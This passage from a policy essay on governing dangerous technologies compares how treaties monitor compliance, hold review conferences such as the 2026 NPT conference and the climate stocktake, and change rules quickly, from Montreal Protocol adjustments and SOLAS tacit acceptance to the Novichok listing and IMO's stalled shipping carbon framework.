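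The agency's board soon affirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that each country can sign on top of its existing one. A country that accepts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of nuclear material. The agency also began to use more satellite pictures and more information from other governments.

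The Additional Protocol came six years after the discovery in Iraq, which is fairly fast for a change of this size, and about 140 countries now apply it. But each country chooses whether to join, and those with something to hide have the most reason to refuse. Iran had not signed it when an exiled opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and twice stopped applying it.

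The dispute over HFC-23 has reached a similar point. After years of checking the figures countries sent in, the technology panel now questions "the completeness of the data". Ozone scientists have an advantage that the nuclear inspectors lacked. HFC-23 spreads through the whole atmosphere, so it shows up in the global total even when nobody knows its source, whereas a hidden enrichment plant may leave no trace detectable from far away.

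### Declarations without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no measurement of this kind. A party that suspects another can consult it or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Since 1987 the parties have also exchanged yearly declarations about their high-security laboratories, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but many do not send them and nobody has the job of verifying them.

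The Soviet Union was a founding party to the treaty, yet in the 1970s it built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly hidden inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no way under the treaty to send investigators, and some respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible.

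Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the institutes, fled to Britain in 1989, about fifteen years after Biopreparat began. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. When the Soviet Union began to file declarations in the late 1980s, it left out the weapons work, so the new information exchange revealed nothing important.

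Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect companies' trade secrets and partly because it thought inspectors would still miss a determined cheat. The second objection has some force, because a brewery and a weapons plant can use similar fermenters, and a small stock of bacteria can grow into a large one within days. But inspections do not have to catch every cheat to be useful. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, and a right to visit on short notice would at least have made the program harder and more expensive to hide.

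### What a designer must settle

Monitoring needs a measurable quantity that stands for the harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a fairly good one, since it plans inspections around the amount of material that might be enough for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The Montreal Protocol mostly limits production and consumption, which companies can count, but the damage depends on emissions, and foam in a wall may release these chemicals decades later. The protocol also exempts chemicals that factories use up as raw material, although some of these leak. Biological weapons have no comparable quantity, and so far AI capability doesn't either. Without a good quantity, inspectors may have to look for suspicious signs instead, such as unexplained purchases or an unusually well-guarded vaccine plant.

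Designers also have to decide who owns the instruments. The station at Gosan could measure emissions from China without Chinese permission because it stands in South Korea. Similarly, after Russia halted on-site inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022, Russia and the United States could still photograph each other's missile bases by satellite. But a few rich countries own most such instruments, and other governments may distrust the results or lose access to them when a budget changes. A shared network with a guaranteed budget would be fairer, though the Kigali talks showed how hard it is to negotiate one. It is probably best to have both nationally owned instruments and a shared network, so that neither a host nor a donor can shut down all the monitoring.

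How much data to publish depends on what it would reveal. American scientists publish their air measurements, so other teams could check the CFC-11 finding. The Ozone Secretariat publishes only the total amount of waste HFC-23 that all countries produce, so outsiders can't compare each country's waste with its reported emissions. The nuclear agency keeps most of its inspection data confidential, with better reason, since the details of an enrichment plant could help someone build another. Commercial secrets rarely justify that much secrecy. A treaty can let a small technical body see the figures for each factory and require every country to publish its national totals and the methods behind them.

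The hardest question is what to do when two measurements conflict. Under the nuclear system, the IAEA's board can refer a country to the Security Council, which may impose sanctions. The chemical weapons treaty lets any party demand a challenge inspection, which the host cannot refuse and which can begin within 12 hours. But no government requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, probably because it would have had to accuse another government openly and risk being wrong. A check that starts automatically, or when a technical body decides it is needed, avoids this problem.

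The ozone regime has compliance procedures too, but they work mainly from countries' own reports. In November 2025 the parties suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs, the first penalty of its kind under the protocol, after the country's own figures showed it had exceeded its limits. A country whose report conflicts with the air measurements has so far faced only requests for more information. This gives countries a reason to misreport. The parties could agree on how large a discrepancy must be, and how long it must last, before a country has to explain it by a deadline or admit independent experts. For HFC-23 the experts' task would be manageable, because the parties that report on the gas have only about fifty relevant factories between them, 23 of them in China.

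## Holding periodic review conferences and stocktakes

Most treaties have a yearly meeting where the parties could act on new measurements and expert reports, but budgets, appointments and current disputes take up much of the time. So every few years, the parties to many treaties set aside a week or a month to review whether the treaty as a whole is working, and sometimes whether its goal is still right.

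When a review has a fixed date, no government has to call for it, which others might take as an accusation. Ministries have to prepare a position, and scientists know when their findings will be most useful. Annual meetings are an unreliable substitute. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention could not hold a substantive discussion at theirs in 2023 or 2024, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

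People who design a review have to decide how often to hold it, what participants may question, who prepares it, who must agree to the result and what the result leads to. Treaty-makers have made these choices very differently.

| Review | Interval | Subject | Who must agree to the result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 5 years | The whole treaty | Every party, in practice | Nothing automatic |
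| Biological Weapons Convention | About 5 years | The whole treaty, including new science | Every party | A work programme until the next review |
| Climate review of 2013–2015 | Repeated once so far | The 2°C goal and progress towards it | Every party for the conclusions, nobody for the experts' report | Negotiators in Paris had to take it into account |
| Global stocktake | 5 years | Collective progress on climate | Every party | Countries must take it into account in their next targets |
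| World Trade Organization (WTO) trade policy review | 3, 5 or 7 years | One member's trade policy | Nobody | Nothing automatic |
| OECD anti-bribery review | Several years | One country's enforcement | Every member except the one under review | Follow-up reports |

Review conferences are commonly held five years apart, but many parties to the biological weapons treaty came to think that a brief look at the science every five years was too slow. More frequent conferences would leave governments less time to act on one review before preparing the next, and some delegations in Geneva have only one person available. It is probably better to split the work, with experts reporting every year and governments reviewing the whole treaty less often.

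Preparation also matters, but it cannot create agreement. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty held three preparatory meetings before their 2026 conference. The last ended in May 2025 without an agreed agenda, according to Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball's *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (2025).

### Eleven nuclear reviews

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and its parties have reviewed it eleven times. They agreed on a final document at four conferences and on a package of decisions at a fifth, in 1995, which some count as a success. UNIDIR's *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference* shows that most of the agreements were partial.

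| Conference | Result |
|---|---|
| 1975 | Final declaration, written mainly by the president, with governments' reservations attached |
| 1980 | No final document |
| 1985 | Final document that records disagreement over a nuclear test ban |
| 1990 | No final document |
| 1995 | Four decisions, including one to extend the treaty indefinitely, but no agreed review of the previous five years |
| 2000 | Full final document, with 13 steps towards disarmament |
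| 2005 | No final document |
| 2010 | Agreed 64-point action plan, with a review of the past in the president's name only |
| 2015 | No final document, after the United States objected to a plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | No final document, after Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupies |
| 2026 | No final document, after the United States and Iran disagreed over a sentence about Iran |

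The full agreement of 2000 did not last. Negotiators had used wording vague enough for every side to claim victory, and by 2005 several nuclear powers had disowned the 13 steps.

The 1995 conference had more influence because the treaty's initial 25-year term was ending, and the parties had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. The nuclear powers badly wanted an indefinite extension. In return, other governments obtained a resolution on the Middle East, a set of disarmament principles and a stronger review process. They could make that trade only once, and since then the nuclear powers have had much less to lose when a review fails.

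The 2026 conference lasted four weeks and ended on 22 May. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, presented a draft early and kept revising it, cutting it from 13 pages to eight. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five recognised nuclear powers, despite many disagreements, worked together to remove specific commitments on their own arsenals. The draft lost its references to no first use and to a halt in producing bomb material, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It also lost a passage on keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

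Even this weaker text failed, chiefly because of a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet never asked the conference to adopt the document, so formally no country blocked it.

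The draft also had seven paragraphs on improving the review process, which would have set aside time at the next conference, in 2031, for face-to-face discussion of the nuclear powers' reports on themselves. On the last day the United States proposed adopting these paragraphs separately, and Japan agreed. Russia objected, and China said that nobody should pick parts out of a package. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names Iran as a third opponent. The parties lost a modest reform that had little to do with the quarrel over Iran. A conference could avoid this by adopting changes to its own procedure in the first week, before anyone can use them to bargain over other issues.

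### Biological weapons and a lost two decades

Early reviews of the Biological Weapons Convention did change how the treaty worked. The 1986 conference created the yearly declarations described in the previous section. The 1991 conference appointed experts to study verification, and their work led to the protocol talks of the 1990s.

A review conference met in November 2001, four months after the United States rejected the draft protocol. Delegates might have agreed on a smaller set of measures or a pause, but on the last day the American delegation proposed ending the mandate of the group negotiating the protocol. Many other governments wanted to preserve that mandate. The conference could not agree on a final declaration, and its president suspended it for a year to prevent a complete collapse. When delegates returned in November 2002, they agreed only to hold annual meetings on subjects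 such as national laws, disease surveillance and codes of conduct for scientists.

These meetings kept specialists talking, but they had no mandate to negotiate a verification system. Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 review, told delegates that it had broken a "21-year-old deadlock" by putting verification back on the agenda (CBW Events). To get consensus that year, negotiators removed more and more detail from the text on reviewing science, so the working group has had to settle those details since.

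Many governments then did not want to wait for the next review, so in 2024 they planned a special conference for the following year to adopt the science and cooperation mechanisms. Russia stopped the plan by offering its own interpretation of the working group's mandate. Thirty-nine countries submitted a paper with a different interpretation, but the special conference would also have needed consensus.

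### How a climate review got past its opponents

The climate review of 2013 to 2015 had more effect, although governments could not agree on its conclusions either. They had failed to agree on a goal of limiting warming to 2°C at Copenhagen in 2009, and accepted one the next year only on condition that they would review it periodically. The first review also had to consider a stricter limit of 1.5°C, as Fischlin (2016) explains in *A new science-policy interface*.

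The review had two parts. In a "structured expert dialogue", scientists answered delegates' questions, while a separate group of delegates negotiated the conclusions. Andreas Fischlin, a Swiss ecologist, ran the dialogue with Zou Ji of China. Over five meetings, 53 experts gave 60 presentations, and delegates asked about 260 questions. The organisers based their guiding questions on governments' written submissions, sent the questions out in advance and published a summary after each session. Fischlin stresses that delegates need time for follow-up questions. Presentations took more than the planned third of the time, but discussion still took more than half.

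The two facilitators then wrote the final report, and governments did not negotiate its wording. The UN climate convention's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015) rejected the idea that warming of up to 2°C was safe. It recommended treating 2°C as a "defence line" and keeping warming as far below it as possible. Experts thought that at 1.5°C up to half of coral reefs might survive and sea-level rise might stay below a metre. The facilitators acknowledged that the science on 1.5°C was weaker than on 2°C, and that limiting warming to 1.5°C would cost more and rely more on removing carbon dioxide from the air.

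SciDev.Net's *India and Saudi Arabia reject science for 1.5 degrees goal* (2015) reported that Saudi Arabia had blocked adoption of the review in June 2015, and that this would stop negotiators from using the science. On 4 December, during the Paris conference, the two bodies responsible for the review reported that they could not agree on any text (Allan, Antonich and colleagues, *Paris Highlights*, 2015). The campaigners' newsletter ECO complained in *Unstructured Indecision* (2015) that Saudi Arabia, China and India had wanted purely procedural conclusions.

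Governments still adopted the Paris Agreement eight days later, with the goal of holding warming "well below 2°C" and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The French presidency had also drafted a decision that took note of the dialogue and its ten main messages (UNFCCC's *The 2013−2015 review*, 2015). The final decision on the review contains the same temperature goal as the treaty, according to the UNFCCC's *Summary of the SED*.

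Accounts differ on how much credit the dialogue deserves for the 1.5°C goal. Benjamin and Thomas (2019), in *1.5 To Stay Alive?*, describe a long struggle by small island states but conclude that the goal "resulted mainly" from the dialogue. Climate Analytics (2015) gives more credit to diplomacy. By 2009, four years before the dialogue began, more than 100 vulnerable countries were asking for 1.5°C, and many other governments joined them in Paris.

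The dialogue did not create the demand for 1.5°C. Its influence is easier to see in the goal's other half, keeping warming "well below 2 °C", which the facilitators had suggested in almost the same words. The facilitators also had a formal route into the talks, because governments had decided in 2011 that the negotiations leading to Paris "shall be informed" by the review, among other sources (UNFCCC). Most likely, the vulnerable countries supplied the political pressure, and the dialogue made it much harder to argue that 2°C was safe. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that by 9 December most governments would accept a mention of 1.5°C if it came with provisions on matters such as finance and fairness.

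Oil exporters had argued in Paris that there was too little research on 1.5°C. Governments therefore asked the IPCC for a special report, which it published in 2018. The report found that even at 1.5°C, 70% to 90% of warm-water coral reefs would disappear, a much worse outlook than the dialogue's experts had given.

To avoid another surprise like the first review, the parties agreed before the second began in 2020 that it would "not result in an alteration or redefinition" of the goal (UNFCCC). There is a reasonable case for keeping the Paris goal stable, since governments and companies had started to plan around it. But the agreement also meant that the second review could not lead to a change in the goal, and the first had mattered because it did.

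### The global stocktake

Countries set their own emissions targets under the Paris Agreement, and the global stocktake is meant to get them to strengthen those targets. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that, during the negotiations, governments converged on a meeting every five years at which countries could strengthen their targets but would not have to. The European Union complained that the mechanism had become much weaker. Under the final text, each new target must go further than the last, and countries must take the stocktake's outcome into account.

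A stocktake lasts about two years. Governments, UN bodies and others submit information, which experts and delegates then discuss in a technical dialogue similar to the one held before the Paris Agreement. Finally, ministers negotiate a conclusion. The stocktake covers only collective progress, so no country has to explain its own record.

The first stocktake ended in Dubai in December 2023. Governments recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting global emissions by 43% between 2019 and 2030, and that they were not on course to do so. They called on countries to contribute to tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, doubling the rate of improvement in energy efficiency, and "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". No earlier UN climate conference had called for a move away from fossil fuels as a whole.

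The stocktake's effect on national targets is hard to measure and looks small. New targets were due in February 2025, but only 13 of 195 parties met the deadline. The UN climate secretariat examined 64 targets submitted by that September, and 88% of the countries that submitted them said the stocktake had informed their targets. This is weak evidence of an effect, because the agreement required countries to explain how the stocktake had informed their targets, and they would have had to submit new targets even without a stocktake.

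The UN Environment Programme's estimates of future warming are more useful. In November 2025 it projected warming of 2.3°C to 2.5°C this century if countries met their targets in full, compared with 2.6°C to 2.8°C a year earlier. But changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of that improvement, and the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement was expected to cancel another 0.1°C. That leaves about 0.1°C, and nobody can say how much of it the stocktake caused.

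Governments also could not agree in Baku in 2024 on the terms of a dialogue about carrying out the Dubai conclusions, partly because some oil producers did not want to single out the passage on fossil fuels. The second stocktake began gathering information in November 2026 and may lack some of the reports it needs because of the dispute over the IPCC's timetable.

### Reviewing one country at a time

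The WTO's trade policy reviews examine one member at a time. The four largest traders face a review every three years, the next sixteen every five, and most others every seven. WTO staff write a report on the country's trade policy, and the country's government writes another. Other members send written questions and then meet in Geneva to discuss the reports with the government. Nobody may use the findings to enforce a legal obligation or settle a dispute.

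This makes governments more willing to accept the reviews, but it also makes the reviews easy to ignore. The reviews give small countries information about their trading partners that the small countries could not afford to collect themselves. However, Arunabha Ghosh found in 2010 that developing countries took a limited part in reviewing others. We have little good evidence that the reviews change trade policy, and such evidence would be hard to get because governments change tariffs for many other reasons.

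Tougher peer review can change behaviour. Members of the OECD's anti-bribery convention promise to prosecute their own companies for bribing foreign officials. Examiners from two other countries visit the country under review, and the members publish a report that the reviewed country cannot veto. Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky studied the effect of a stricter round of reviews, which began in 2010, by surveying foreign companies in Vietnam with a method that hid each company's own answer about bribery. After the round began, companies from member countries became less likely to pay bribes than companies from elsewhere. The study covers only one host country, but it measures conduct, whereas most research on peer review measures participation or officials' opinions of the process.

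### Why reviews fail

A consensus rule gives the most power to the government with the most to hide. The OECD's "consensus minus one" rule works well when one country is under review, because it removes that country's veto. It would have helped less at the 2026 nuclear conference, where several governments had objections and the United States and Iran each wanted criticism of the other. The treaty's rules of procedure allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but the parties have never adopted a final document that way. If they outvoted a nuclear-armed country, the text would be stronger, but that country would probably ignore it.

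Governments also go easier on their strategic partners when they review each other. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten found this in the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members comment on each other's human rights records. They also found that countries were more likely to accept criticism from a partner than from others. A review can reduce the bias toward partners by starting from a report by independent staff who ask every country the same questions, as the WTO does.

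A review can be fair and well attended and still have no effect if no decision depends on it. The 1995 nuclear conference mattered because it was tied to the decision on extending the treaty, and the 2013–2015 climate review mattered because of the Paris negotiations. Both decisions were going to happen anyway, and the reviews came just in time to influence them. A designer can arrange this by scheduling a review shortly before the parties renew a budget, extend a temporary ban or set new limits.

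### When the parties agree on nothing

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out after the 2026 nuclear conference that the treaty's legal obligations still applied. Russia's delegate went further and said the conference had fulfilled its mandate to review the treaty. An American delegate suggested the conference might mark "the end of the relevancy of the Review Conference process."

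Failure to agree on a text matters less if governments would not have carried it out. After the 2022 conference, the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy (2022), a disarmament group, argued that very little of practical value had been lost. It thought the larger problem was that the nuclear powers had not kept the promises they made in 1995, 2000 and 2010. This is a fair judgement of the 2022 draft. But after three failures in a row, the last agreed action plan dates from 2010, so the parties have no newer commitments against which to judge one another.

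The 2001 failure on biological weapons was worse because it removed the only forum for negotiating verification. The climate review did better, even though it ended without agreed conclusions, because the experts' report was already public and could feed into a larger negotiation. A review is therefore more likely to survive a deadlock if independent staff or facilitators publish their findings before governments begin to negotiate. It also helps to decide beforehand which work will continue after a deadlock, so that a country cannot stop a technical programme by refusing to approve a political declaration.

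## Changing the rules without a new treaty

A review conference may agree that a rule is out of date, but the rule still applies until the parties change it. Many treaties include ways to change rules faster than by ordinary amendment. These differ mainly in whether a majority can bind the governments it outvotes, and whether a government that does nothing counts as accepting or refusing the change.

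### Tightening controls on a listed chemical

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can use a procedure called adjustment to tighten the controls on a chemical it already lists. They can lower the amount that countries may make or consume, or bring forward the deadline for stopping. They can also revise the official figure for how much ozone a tonne of the chemical destroys, which determines how much it counts towards a country's limit. They cannot use an adjustment to add a chemical to the list or to create a new kind of duty, such as licensing trade.

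1. The assessment panels report, since the protocol requires the parties to base adjustments on their findings.
2. A party proposes a change, and the Ozone Secretariat sends the text to all the others at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. At the meeting the parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote. The change then needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones.
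4. The UN Secretary-General formally notifies every party. Six months later the adjustment binds them all, and no parliament has to ratify it.

A government that dislikes an adjustment cannot opt out without leaving the protocol. The two separate majorities make this easier to accept. About three-quarters of the 198 parties count as developing countries, so without the required majority of rich countries they could outvote the rich countries on their own. The original 1987 rule favoured rich countries, because the two-thirds majority had to account for at least half of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. The parties replaced it in 1990, when they were trying to persuade China and India to join.

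They have never held such a vote, and every adjustment so far has passed by consensus. The voting rule probably still helps, because a government thinking of blocking a change alone knows that the others could outvote it.

Adjustments were frequent in the protocol's early years. UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003) lists adjustments at five meetings between 1990 and 1999. At the first, in London, the parties used an adjustment to turn a planned 50% cut in the main CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and it took effect in March 1991. They also added ten more CFCs and two solvents to the list, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *47th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2025). That required an amendment, which did not take effect until August 1992.

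Once a chemical is on the list, the parties can change its phase-out schedule more quickly than they could add it. They added HCFCs, an early substitute for CFCs, by amendment in 1992. In September 2007 they agreed to an adjustment that brought the final phase-out forward by ten years, and it took effect in May 2008.

### The long road to Kigali

HFCs replaced both CFCs and HCFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They do almost no harm to the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. They were not on the protocol's list, so controlling them required an amendment.

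In the spring of 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed amending the Montreal Protocol to cover HFCs, and the United States, Canada and Mexico made their own proposal later that year. India, China and several Gulf states objected that HFCs don't harm ozone and so belonged under the climate treaty. They also worried about the price of substitutes and whether these would work in very hot places. China's position began to shift in 2013, when the Chinese and American presidents agreed to work together on HFCs. At the end of 2015 the parties agreed to negotiate an amendment the following year, and they adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016.

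The amendment has different timetables for different countries. Most developed countries began cutting in 2019 and must reach an 85% cut by 2036. Most developing countries froze their consumption in 2024, while India, Pakistan, Iran and several Gulf states have until 2028.

Chatham House advises drafting agreements early and cites Kigali as support, because a complete American-led text existed years before governments were willing to adopt it. The draft probably shortened the last stage, but governments spent most of the seven and a half years arguing over who would cut first and who would pay, which a finished text could not settle.

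The Kigali Amendment took effect on 1 January 2019. It had the required minimum of only twenty ratifications by November 2017, so the fixed starting date delayed it longer than ratification did. By July 2025, 163 parties had ratified it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, and the remaining 35 had no duty to cut HFCs.

### Counting silence as consent

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body for shipping, learned that ratification can work badly for technical rules. Its members adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety of life at sea (SOLAS) six times between 1966 and 1973. Each amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and according to IMO's *Conventions*, none got it. Few governments seem to have objected strongly, but amending a rule on lifeboats took more acceptances than bringing the whole convention into force had, and most ministries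 had more urgent work.

The members therefore wrote a new convention in 1974, which included the amendments that had not yet taken effect. It also introduced tacit acceptance, so a government's failure to respond no longer holds up a change. Each change takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object first.

IMO's safety committee can adopt a SOLAS amendment by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, provided at least a third of all parties attend. Governments then have two years to object, or as little as one if the committee decides so. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it counts as accepted and takes effect six months later. Amendments to the articles of the convention and the first chapter of its annex still need explicit acceptance by two-thirds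 of the parties, as the text reprinted with South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* shows.

The car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Belgium in March 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. In April 1988 the committee adopted a rule requiring indicators on the bridge to show whether such doors are shut. The rule took effect eighteen months later, in October 1989.

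IMO's members do not always want to move this fast. Shipyards and crews complained about constant changes, so most SOLAS amendments now take effect together every four years. A resolution from May 2016, published by the UK government (2020), set July 2019 as the date of acceptance for its amendments, which took effect in January 2020. The procedure would have allowed them to take effect about two years sooner.

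The tonnage test gives a lot of power to a few governments. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's tonnage, mostly for owners in other countries, so they could block a change with the support of only one or two other countries with large registers.

### Listing the Novichoks

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so the Novichok attack in Salisbury in March 2018 was already illegal. But Novichoks were not on the treaty's schedules, which list the chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. Under Schedule 1, the strictest, a country may also keep no more than a tonne of the listed chemicals in total, and only for purposes such as medicine or testing protective equipment.

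Governments can change the schedules through the treaty's simplified procedure for technical and administrative matters. The organisation's director-general evaluates each proposal, and its 41-member executive council has 90 days to recommend that the parties accept or reject it. The parties then have another 90 days to object. If none objects, the recommendation stands. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces it. The whole process takes about a year.

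On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok-type agents. The council recommended this 90 days later, on 14 January 2019. Russia had meanwhile proposed its own list, but the organisation's technical staff thought one group of chemicals on it did not meet the criteria, and the council could not agree on the list. A government then objected to the Western proposal, so it went to the yearly conference of all the parties, which has to decide when even one government objects.

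Russia dropped the disputed group, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 and applied to every party without ratification. They were the first additions to the schedules since the treaty came into force in 1997. The objection delayed the process by about eight months, but the objecting government could not block the proposal alone, because the conference can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote.

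### An amendment stuck at nine

In July 2012 a company working with a Haida village in western Canada dumped about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific. It hoped the iron would feed a bloom of plankton, which would absorb carbon dioxide and feed salmon. Parties to the London Protocol, the main modern treaty on dumping at sea, had agreed in 2008 that fertilising the ocean in this way should be allowed only for research, and in 2010 they adopted a method for judging what counts as research. Neither resolution was binding. According to Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025), the parties tried to make this approach binding with an amendment in October 2013.

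The amendment covers marine geoengineering, which means deliberately altering natural processes in the sea, for instance to counteract climate change, in ways that could do serious harm. Governments must not let anyone put material into the sea for a technique listed in a new annex, unless the annex allows permits for it. So far the annex lists only ocean fertilisation, and it allows permits only for genuine research that has passed a risk assessment.

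Two-thirds of the parties, currently 37 of 55, must accept the amendment before it takes effect. Britain was the first to accept, in June 2016, according to Maritime Professional's *UK First to Accept Marine Geoengineering Amendments*. By November 2025 nine had accepted, three more than a year before (Dixon, 2025, *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025*). At that rate, the amendment would take effect in about 2035, and only for the countries that had accepted it.

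Meanwhile, companies are running or planning many projects that use the sea to remove carbon dioxide, and they hope to sell carbon credits. Dixon reports concern among governments that some of these projects have no permit and do not share their results. The parties want to add other techniques to the annex, such as making seawater more alkaline or sinking seaweed and crop waste, but they disagree about whether they can amend an amendment that is not yet in force.

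Opposition does not seem to be the main cause of the delay. Most parties have no such projects in their waters, and the resolutions of 2008 and 2010 may make a binding rule seem less urgent. The same treaty can change quickly when the rule is in an annex. In November 2006 the parties allowed carbon dioxide to be stored under the seabed by adding it to an existing annex of permitted materials. Changes to that annex take effect after 100 days for every party that does not opt out, and this one did in February 2007.

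Exporting carbon dioxide for storage was harder, because the ban on exporting waste was in one of the treaty's articles. The parties amended the article in 2009, but by November 2025 only 15 had accepted the amendment. Since 2019 the parties have allowed any country to apply it provisionally, and twelve now do. Provisional application works well for an amendment that permits something, because the countries that want to trade can go ahead. It would be much less useful for the ban on geoengineering, because most governments that volunteered would be ones that already planned to restrain their companies.

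### How long each change took

The table gives the time from adoption to legal effect, to the nearest month. For the two amendments that have not yet taken effect, it gives the time from adoption to November 2025.

| Change | Route | Adopted | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing carbon dioxide under the seabed | London Protocol, annex change | November 2006 | February 2007 | 3 |
| Novichok-type agents added to the schedules | Chemical weapons treaty, simplified procedure | November 2019 | June 2020 | 6 |
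| Full phase-out of the main CFCs | Montreal Protocol, adjustment | June 1990 | March 1991 | 8 |
| Faster phase-out of HCFCs | Montreal Protocol, adjustment | September 2007 | May 2008 | 8 |
| Indicators for ferry doors | SOLAS, tacit acceptance | April 1988 | October 1989 | 18 |
| More CFCs and two solvents added | Montreal Protocol, amendment | June 1990 | August 1992 | 25 |
| Cuts in HFCs (Kigali) | Montreal Protocol, amendment | October 2016 | January 2019 | 27 |
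| SOLAS amendments of 2016 | SOLAS, tacit acceptance | May 2016 | January 2020 | 43 |
| Limits on marine geoengineering | London Protocol, amendment | October 2013 | No, 9 of 37 acceptances | 145 |
| Exporting carbon dioxide for storage | London Protocol, amendment | October 2009 | No, 15 of 37 acceptances | 192 |

Fast procedures shorten only this last stage. Governments adopted the new chemical schedules nearly 21 months after the Salisbury attack, and adopted the Kigali Amendment more than seven years after the first proposal.

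### Is a carbon price a technical rule?

Most of the fast routes cover technical rules, and governments do not always agree on which rules are technical. IMO's current dispute over shipping emissions is the example with the most money at stake. In April 2025 its environment committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, which would limit the greenhouse gases that a ship's fuel produces per unit of energy. Ships over the limits would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund. The framework would amend MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, which also uses tacit acceptance.

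When the committee met that October to adopt the framework, the United States asked for explicit rather than tacit acceptance, Lloyd's List reported. MARPOL lets the committee choose this when it adopts an amendment. The choice determines whether a government that does nothing helps or hurts the framework. ENGINE, a trade publication, counts 108 parties to the relevant part of MARPOL. Under tacit acceptance, 36 of them would have to object to stop the framework. Under explicit acceptance, 72 would have to accept it, and their fleets would have to make up half of the world's tonnage.

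The draft also contained fixed dates that assumed tacit acceptance would take 16 months. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) points out that with explicit acceptance, some duties might have been due to start before they became law. The committee never voted on the question. Instead, it voted 57 to 49 for Saudi Arabia's motion to adjourn for a year (DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*).

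BIMCO, which represents shipowners, thinks the framework is unlike MARPOL's usual rules because it demands scarce, expensive fuels and would collect vast sums. It still wants IMO to keep tacit acceptance, since shipping companies need to know when a rule will start. IMO's lawyers had advised that MARPOL could include a charge if the parties decided it should. But by late 2026 several delegations were arguing that mandatory payments did not belong in that part of the treaty, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026).

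The opponents include large oil exporters with an obvious interest in delay, but their objection has some merit. Legislatures guard the power to raise money more closely than almost any other, and few can have expected a treaty on oil spills and sewage to lead to a global charge. But cost alone can't make a rule political, since IMO used tacit acceptance to tighten the limit on sulphur in fuel, which also costs shipowners a great deal. Drafters could avoid much of this argument by stating in the original treaty whether the fast procedure may create payments or funds.

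The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and did not vote on adoption. Arsenio Dominguez, who heads IMO, said forcing a decision could make later work on guidelines and certification harder (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Governments instead agreed on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline would let companies meet their targets by investing in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, whereas the framework would have made them pay.

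### What governments give up for speed

Governments tend to limit what fast procedures can change because they are wary of being bound by rules they haven't seen. The drafters of the chemical weapons treaty excluded the rules on challenge inspections, the most intrusive part of the system, from simplified changes. The ozone treaty's drafters did not allow adjustments to add new chemicals. Governments may also agree only to weaker duties at the start if they know that others can tighten them later, but this is hard to show because duties that nobody agreed to leave little trace in the record.

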